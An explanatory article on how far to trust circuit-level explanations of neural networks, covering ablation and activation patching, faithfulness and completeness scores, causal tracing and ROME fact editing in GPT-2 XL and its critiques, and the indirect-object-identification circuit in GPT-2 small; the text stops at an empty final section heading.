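# How far to trust circuit-level explanations of neural networks that are not stated in terms of weights

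## What a circuit-level explanation claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody has written down what those weights do. A circuit-level explanation tries to account for one behaviour by identifying a small set of the network's internal parts and describing what each contributes. Researchers have published such explanations for a range of behaviours, including simple ones such as repeating a phrase or naming a year later than a given one. Most of these explanations rest on measurements taken while the network runs and involve little direct examination of the weights. How far to trust them depends on what they claim and how researchers have tested them.

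### Activations, weights and circuits

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fixes. Activations are the numbers, or lists of numbers (vectors), that the network computes internally as it processes a particular input. If a unit receives the activation 2, multiplies it by the weight 3 and passes on 6, the next input can change the 2 and the 6 but not the 3.

Most modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a shared channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head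 "attends" to some earlier positions more than others and brings over a transformed version of what it reads there. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, passing its vector through simple units called neurons. Finally, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities.

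A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern of activation that a separate algorithm has extracted because it seems to track one concept. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into another's input. A circuit is a set of components and edges said to produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes circuits for a whole task, which researchers derive from a dataset of similar prompts, from circuits for a single prompt.

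### One behaviour explained twice

Given the text A B C A B, where each letter is a token, many language models predict C next, even when the tokens are random. In small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues traced this to two heads. One, in the first layer, attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the current position, so C's position carries information about the B before it. At the second B, the other head, which they named an induction head, attends to C's position because it carries that information, and raises the logit of C.

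That is an activation-level explanation. It describes which components matter and what they carry, but not how the weights produce the attention patterns. The evidence for it comes from running the model and observing that these patterns point to the right place, including on random sequences repeated three times.

A weight-level explanation identifies which weights carry out each step and how. An attention head's weights combine into two matrices. The query-key matrix determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the output-value matrix determines which logits rise or fall once the head attends to a token. If the explanation of induction is right, the query-key matrix, combined with the weights of the previous-token head, should produce high attention scores for identical tokens, and the output-value matrix should make each token raise its own logit. Elhage and colleagues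 tested this by multiplying out the matrices. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each resulting table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they summarised it by its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that groups of tokens raise their own scores. By this measure, both matrices were strongly positive for all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues note that the measure is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some token it is supposed to copy.

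The weight-level account applies to more inputs, because the weights stay the same for every input, while attention patterns are known only for texts that somebody has run through the model. It is also much harder to produce. Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they had made little progress in understanding them. In larger models, researchers usually rely on activations instead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit of 26 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, some of them induction heads. The researchers wrote that they had skipped some validations for lack of time, including a weight-level check of the induction heads.

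### Location, content and mechanism

At minimum, an explanation of induction is a location claim, which is a claim that certain components matter causally for the behaviour. To support it, researchers disable the two heads and check that the model gets worse at repeating sequences. This should hurt performance more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads, a comparison Barez and colleagues recommend.

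A content claim adds that a component's activation stands for a particular piece of information, for instance that the vector the first head writes at C's position stands for "the token before this one was B". Disabling the head cannot establish this, because it removes everything the head carried. A better experiment changes only that piece of information. The experimenter takes the first head's output from a text in which X comes before C, inserts it into the original run, and checks whether the induction head now attends to C when the current token is X and no longer does so when it is B. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution that even isolating a single path between two components and showing that it matters does not show which information travels along it.

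A mechanism claim is that the model computes its answer through a particular sequence of steps, which here are marking each position with its predecessor, finding the mark that matches the current token, and copying. Supporting it requires a content claim for every step, evidence that each step feeds the next in the stated order, and some reason to think that no other route does the same job. Location evidence does little to rule out other routes, because a correct circuit diagram can omit a second mechanism that runs alongside the first. Diagrams with different parts can also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five language models and found that the wiring differed with how common the tokens were, but found no reliable sign that the underlying computation differed.

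### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with an uninformative value and seeing what changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on half of all prompts, including the current one, and 2 on the rest. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average, 5. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly chosen prompt, which is either 8 or 2.

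Wang and colleagues decided against zeros because 0 is an arbitrary number and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. Mean ablation keeps the offset and removes only what varies across the prompts used to compute the average. But the neuron in the example never takes the value 5 or 0, so mean ablation also gives the rest of the network an input it never received in training. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this reason for substituting activations from real inputs. Resampling avoids the problem for each component taken singly, but the substituted activation carries a lot of information about some other prompt.

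In activation patching, the researcher uses this deliberately, choosing the other prompt to differ from the first in one respect instead of drawing it at random. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, runs it again on "The Colosseum is in", and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the component has to do with which landmark the sentence is about. The experiment would not reveal whether the component also matters for something both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a place.

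Heimersheim and Nanda count such control as an advantage and advise patching over ablation in most situations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) preferred mean ablation for validating whole circuits. In its early experiments, patching made it much easier to score well but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to much more complete ones. The two preferences are compatible. A narrow contrast between prompts is good for finding out what one component tracks. But a circuit that supposedly produces the entire behaviour should also supply what the two prompts have in common, and patching provides that information without the circuit having to compute it. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice of method can also change which circuit a search returns for the same model and task.

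Patching can run in two directions between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by copying its corrupted activations into the clean run and checking whether the answer breaks. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer by copying its clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can find different parts, using a toy case in which components A and B feed a component C and only C connects to the output.

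| How C depends on A and B | Single components that noising finds | Single components that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | A, B, C | C |
| C needs at least one (OR) | C | A, B, C |

In the AND case, corrupting either A or B is enough to stop C, but restoring only one of them doesn't help because the other is still corrupted. In the OR case, corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works, and restoring either one is enough. C appears in every cell of the table, and it is the only component in the denoising column of the AND row, even though it depends on the results of A and B. C's clean activation already contains those results, so a component that restores the answer is not necessarily where the model worked it out.

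OR-like arrangements occur in real models as backup components, which take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70 per cent of what a removed component had contributed, so noising would have shown only the remaining 30 per cent. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalised the toy case and included components whose contributions add up, which both noising and denoising find. They sorted the edges of GPT-2 small by which method had found them, then removed either one or two edges leading into the same component. Among the AND-like edges, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. Among the additive edges, removing the second made a much larger difference. They report that removing a single OR-like edge had little effect, but this result is not very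 informative, because edges were classed as OR-like only if noising had missed them. Most automated searches for circuits use only noising, so they tend to return only part of each OR-like group.

### Scoring a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use subject-verb agreement as a test task. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and the difference between the two logits, averaged over many sentences, measures performance. Three such measurements are needed: one for the full model, one for the circuit (everything outside it ablated), and one for the empty circuit (every component under study ablated). The faithfulness score is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit retains:

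faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

If the full model scores 3.5, an empty circuit scores 0.5 and the circuit being tested scores 3.0, this gives (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.5 / 3.0, or about 0.83.

Subtracting the empty circuit's score can change the result. Wang and colleagues compared circuit and model directly, which in this example would give 3.0 / 3.5, or 0.86. If the empty circuit scored 2.0, the direct ratio would still be 0.86, but the formula would give 0.67, because most of the circuit's score would remain even if its components did nothing informative. The survey by Barez and colleagues also defines sufficiency by the direct ratio, so two published percentages may not measure the same thing. All of these measures are averages, so a mean of 3.0 can come from 3.0 on every sentence, or from 6.0 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

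A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still leave out half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two identical sub-circuits that run in parallel. Either one suffices, so a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar after researchers knock out any subset of the circuit's components from both. In the parallel example, knocking out the sub-circuit that was found reduces the circuit to the empty value of 0.5, but the full model stays at 3.5 because the other sub-circuit still works. The gap of 3.0 shows that the circuit is incomplete. Testing every subset is impractical for all but small circuits. A circuit with 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so researchers sample them or search for subsets that produce large gaps.

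Many later papers use a test that takes less compute under the same name. They ablate only the circuit and apply the same formula to the rest of the model. The ideal score is 0. If the rest of the model still reaches 2.0 in the running example, the score is (2.0 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.5, so half of the performance did not depend on the circuit. This test has its own limitation, which Chen and colleagues derived. If C needs both A and B, a proposed circuit that includes A but omits B gets a perfect removal score, because removing A is enough to stop C, yet its faithfulness is 0. If C needs only one of A and B, the same circuit has perfect faithfulness but fails the removal test, so neither score can replace the other.

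Faithfulness is easier to achieve than completeness. When Chen and colleagues searched with noising and denoising combined, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, but removing them did more damage. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which built a small model as a testbed, reports 20-neuron circuits for 16 prompts. Fourteen had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted token to a fifth or less in only 11. Some of the shortfall came from redundant pathways that supported the same token. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique.

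Minimality requires that the circuit contain no irrelevant components. Wang and colleagues test this by checking that, for each component, there is some set of other components whose removal leaves a circuit that performs substantially differently with and without the component. Other components are removed first because some may act as backups. If two sub-circuits do the same job, removing part of one changes nothing while the other is intact. A circuit that meets this standard need not be the smallest that would do the job, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest.

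Barez and colleagues write that in practice a circuit is "rarely sparse, necessary, and sufficient at the same time" and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. They cite no study for that range, so it is best read as expert judgement. They attribute the shortfall to distributed representations, redundant pathways, and components outside the circuit that handle edge cases. Results can be better on narrow tasks. Arora and colleagues report nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement with about 200 MLP neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences built from four simple templates. In their survey, Barez and colleagues also criticise the common use of hand-picked examples, missing baselines and unreported failures. They propose that researchers report stability across random seeds and paraphrases alongside necessity and sufficiency.

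### Two components that cancel

Even a circuit with perfect scores can misdescribe the model. Suppose a set of components R produces the full 3.5 of the running example, and that there are two more components outside it. P always adds 2 to the logit difference and Q always subtracts 2. Neither reads the other's output. With zero ablation the sums are easy:

| Components removed | Logit difference | Faithfulness score of what remains |
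|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| P | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Q | 5.5 | 1.67 |
| P and Q | 3.5 | 1.00 |

Removing either P or Q changes the output a lot, but removing both changes nothing. R alone is therefore perfectly faithful, and it is complete by both definitions. If we remove any part of R from both the circuit and the full model, P and Q still cancel in the model, so the two outputs match. Ablating all of R from the model leaves 0.5 + 2 − 2 = 0.5, the empty value. R is also minimal if each of its components contributes to the output. Adding P and Q to R gives a larger circuit that is just as faithful and complete. It is still minimal, because removing P or Q alone changes the result by 2. Both circuits meet the criteria, but they give different accounts of what happens inside the model.

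Exact cancellation is an idealized case, but components that oppose each other are fairly common. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lowered the score of the right answer, and Elhage and colleagues saw signs of heads and neurons that remove information from the residual stream by writing its negative. A circuit that includes the helpful components but omits the opposing ones can score above 1, as in the third row of the table. Heimersheim and Nanda call how to judge such circuits an unsolved problem.

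Even if P and Q always cancel, an explanation that omits them is not mechanistically faithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe the computation the model performs. It still predicts the unmodified model's output, and the location claim "R suffices" is true, but an engineer who edits P because the circuit diagram leaves it out will move the logit difference by 2. Researchers can detect the pair by ablating components outside the circuit one at a time. If the contributions of P and Q vary from prompt to prompt, researchers can also resample the two from different prompts so that they no longer match. Resampling both from the same prompt preserves the cancellation. The pair would also be visible in the weights, which would show the two components writing in opposite directions.

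## Causal tracing of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

After the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the language model GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where in its 48 layers the model stores such facts. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store them. Their main method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, so it measures activations, but their conclusion is about weights. Most of the later criticism concerns this inference from activations to weights.

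### The three runs

Causal tracing runs the model on one prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all its activations and notes the probability of the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", before the first layer reads them. The other words stay intact. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
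3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token position, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The total effect is the answer's clean probability minus its corrupted probability. The indirect effect of an activation is the answer's probability with that activation restored minus its corrupted probability.

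Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. On average the noise cut the probability of the correct token from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then repeated the restored run for every layer and position, and found large effects in two regions. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers.

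| Restored activations | Token position | Average indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | end of subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | end of subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | end of subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | end of prompt | about 8 | 43% |

The MLP and attention figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had almost no effect, which Meng and colleagues took as a sign that the information builds up over many layers.

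Causal tracing is a denoising test, so an activation could have a large effect merely because it carries results from earlier layers. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by restoring the residual stream at the end of the subject while freezing the MLP layers at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. Freezing the attention layers did not produce this pattern. So information about the subject apparently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before it is useful, and their processing is complete by the time it reaches the higher layers.

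From this they proposed a mechanism. Each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

Some prompts do not fit the average pattern. For a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive activations were at "Windows" and not at the end of the name, and the model's answer about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters did not depend on the word "Electric". Tracing also adds noise only to the subject, so it highlights places where information about the subject matters and can miss others. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) argues that this focus on the subject causes edits to change answers that should stay the same. It is also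 unclear what a restored activation represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that causal tracing identifies this almost entirely from how the model uses the activation, and hardly at all from the information it carries. A vector that restores the answer "Seattle" could represent Seattle, or it could represent the Space Needle, in which case the model would still have to look up the city.

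### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues knew that tracing alone reveals little about weights, so they built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), as a second line of evidence. If a middle MLP layer stores facts in the way they proposed, they should be able to replace one fact by changing only that layer.

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get its neurons' activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which a vector of neuron activations is the key k and the layer's output Wk is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first computes a key k\* for the Space Needle by averaging the neuron activations at the end of that name over a set of short texts. It then searches for a value v\*. This is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when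 it replaces the layer's normal output at that token, without changing much what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes the matrix:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is estimated from Wikipedia and summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the Space Needle's key now retrieves the new value. Of all the changes to W that achieve this, the formula gives the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by squared error.

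Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for practically all the original prompts and for 96.4 per cent of rephrased ones. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the model favoured the true answer in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Other editing methods either failed to carry over to rephrased prompts or also changed the answers for similar subjects. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Edits at around layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate understanding of where and how the model stores facts.

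### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

The tracing and editing results matched on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether they also match for individual facts. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, then facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to overwrite at that layer than facts with a weak effect there.

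They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it recalls correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and applied ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 achieves 0.6 of a possible 0.8, so it scores 0.75.

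At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in edit success each variable explains:

| Predictor of edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
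| Both | 94.8% |

Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, for instance at layers 16 to 20. ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9, and edits there still worked on these facts.

ROME achieved an average score of 99 per cent at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7 per cent probably mostly reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. But the result also held when they measured success on rephrasings or side effects on similar subjects instead, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

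Inserting a false fact might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so they also tried four other goals: erasing the true fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gives under noise, and making it give the true answer despite the noise. The last goal, which they call fact forcing, is closest to the set-up of causal tracing. Across all goals and four editing methods, the layer and the tracing effect together explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in edit success than the layer alone. The link was strongest for fact forcing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

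Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact because a change at one layer can override what several other layers, before or after it, add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 17 is no evidence that the old fact was stored there.

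Hase and colleagues point out that their result does not refute causal tracing. In their view, tracing shows where a model's activations carry factual information as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the output. A method can therefore locate the information correctly and still be useless for choosing where to edit. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the end of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other positions. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument, because if the two questions are separate, ROME's success can't confirm what tracing found about layers.

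### What a successful edit is evidence for

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit supports a location claim at all. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this and, as a control, applied the same procedure to 16 randomly chosen heads. The control often had no noticeable effect, which initially suggested that the selected heads were special.

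But the procedure computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to select the heads, so a head that separates true from false answers poorly is also likely to get a poor vector. To remove this bias, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at a given set of heads. They trained small changes to only the weights of those heads so that the model would prefer true answers. The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training without this restriction, and the best edit at 16 random heads often did too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, though none of the five separated true from false answers well.

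A successful edit therefore shows that the behaviour can be changed from that location, which may be true of many locations. To support a claim about location, the edit has to work better than the best edit elsewhere. The experiment covers one behaviour and attention heads, so it doesn't directly test ROME, but the same problem applies because ROME also finds its value vector by searching for whatever produces the desired answer. By this standard, ROME gives some support to the claim about token position, since edits at other tokens generalised worse or had more unintended effects. Its support for particular layers is much weaker, because in GPT-J an edit at nearly any layer would work.

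### Noise compared with a different landmark

The tracing results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues tried several noise distributions and found similar patterns, but all of them produced vectors that don't correspond to any real word. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) built 145 pairs of prompts to compare adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower.

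In GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject with noise produced the familiar peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, at the end of the subject. When the subject was swapped for another one instead, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers were restored together.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training, so that parts of it stop working normally. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Certain attention heads normally give the correct name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they worked as usual and attended to the name that was now correct. Under noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring a group of heads that feeds into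 them brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

The measure of success matters as well. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject and divided by the sum for the subject's middle tokens, so a ratio above 1 means that the last token matters more:

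| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The last token is ahead in three of the four cases, so its importance is not just a product of the noise. The size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

Restoring several layers together also makes the peak more pronounced. In Meng and colleagues' original setting, which corrupts the subject with noise and measures probability, restoring ten MLP layers jointly gave a peak 1.59 times as high as the sum of the ten separate effects. Restoring a block may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. In either case, the strong peak is an effect of the whole block, and single layers showed only a weak one. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects wherever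 possible, measuring logit difference, and testing single layers before blocks.

### The storage claim in 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the location claim better than the storage claim. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. All four had the early-to-middle MLP site at the end of the subject, although it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Disabling MLP layers pointed to the same region. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo tried out layers to choose where to edit.

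Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found a more mixed result in 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the early MLP pattern, but in models based on Qwen, the largest effects came from early attention layers. Freezing those attention layers in the corrupted state barely reduced the effect, but switching off attention outputs altogether did support a role for them. Park and Jo also saw early attention effects in Qwen, but as a secondary contribution. Choe and colleagues' main Qwen example is much smaller than theirs, at 1.5 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Both teams corrupted the subject with noise, so neither answers Zhang and Nanda's objection.

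Tracing looks like an unreliable guide to where the model stores a particular fact. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (*KnowledgeDebugger*, 2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings of the prompt, and the results pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. They also used ROME at layer 17 to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, and converted the residual stream into word predictions at each layer. "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24, whereas in the unedited model the "South" of "South Africa" became the top prediction only at layer 42. If the edit had simply replaced the old entry in the model's memory, we would expect the new answer to appear at a similar depth. These are case studies of a few prompts, but they fit the larger result from Hase and colleagues.

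Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni and colleagues got around this by planting facts in weights they had chosen. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups, and let the training on each group change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the output but mostly missed the weights that held them, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method that was given the true location erased the details thoroughly, and the erasure resisted such attacks.

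Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts, and found that even near-perfect knowledge of where a fact is stored may not help in choosing where to intervene. Their localisation score ranked true storage sites above others 98.1 per cent of the time, but the storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 targets, about the rate expected by chance. For 35 of the 36, the better choice was a set of small added matrices, almost regardless of where the fact was stored. Both findings can be right, because Qian and colleagues judge an intervention by forgetting minus collateral damage, while Boglioni and colleagues stress whether the knowledge can resurface. Qian and colleagues' experiment is the stronger confirmation of the distinction Hase and colleagues drew, because the storage site is known and not inferred from tracing. However, planted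 facts can't show where normal training stores facts.

The view that MLP layers store facts remains common. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence for it strong, but much of the work it cites relies on editing models, and Wang and Veitch's result makes that kind of evidence less persuasive. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers somewhat more specific support. It reports neurons in early MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond selectively to one person or thing and affect what the model recalls about it. The effect is clearest for well-known entities and weaker in the other models tested.

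Some researchers now test the weights directly. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) takes versions of a model from before and after extra training on new facts, and copies the newer weights into chosen components of the older model at chosen tokens. If the older model then produces a new fact, those weights are sufficient for it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes knowledge of particular people from models that process images and text, also combines causal tracing with transplanted weights, on the grounds that a component can be causally involved without being an editable store. Grafting needs a copy of the model from before it learned the fact, so it suits facts added in later training better than facts GPT-2 XL learned in its original training, such as the Space Needle's location.

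## The GPT-2 circuit for naming the right person

Causal tracing identifies a region of a network. Wang and colleagues offered a more ambitious explanation when they described a circuit in GPT-2 small in which 26 attention heads each have a role and together carry out an algorithm. The circuit has become a standard test case, and several teams have since audited it.

In the task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The most plausible wrong answer is the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues generated sentences by filling 15 templates with names, places and objects, putting either the indirect object or the subject first. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher than the subject's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of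 cases.

The proposed algorithm is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Seven groups of heads have a part in it:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it is |
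| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and send the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

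### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching changes one head and lets every later component change in response, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct connection from a sender head to a receiver, either the final logits or an input of another head.

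1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, giving the sender its activation from the three-name version and freezing every other head at its original activation. Record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the IOI sentence a last time with the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

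If the logit difference drops in the last run, the path matters. MLP layers recompute throughout, so a "direct" path may pass through them.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They patched the paths from each head to the logits and found three heads, the name movers, that strongly favour the right name, and two that work against it. The name movers gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. As a further check, this time using the weights, they multiplied the model's vector for a name by a name mover's output-value matrix and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95 per cent of samples, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

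A head's attention to earlier positions depends on how well their key vectors match the query vector from its current position. The head then moves the value vectors of the positions it attends to. Patching paths into the name movers' queries revealed the four S-inhibition heads. When all four were patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues copied these heads' activations from altered sentences that reversed or randomised one or both signals. The resulting logit differences were:

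| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the token signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". If each signal is coded as 1 for original, 0 for random and −1 for reversed, the sum 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token fits all six values with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline. The experiment is good evidence for a content claim because it changes only specific information.

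Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads as inputs. Altering the position signal in these heads' outputs had at least 88 per cent of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while substituting other names at the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The position signal therefore seems to originate in the duplicate-token and induction heads. The previous-token heads are one step earlier in the circuit and were identified by their effect on the induction heads' keys.

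Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this account. They did not work out how the induction heads, whose usual role is copying, produce output that serves as a pointer to a position. The circuit also contains no MLP layers. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads depend on processing that the circuit diagram leaves out.

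### Faithful on average, but not complete

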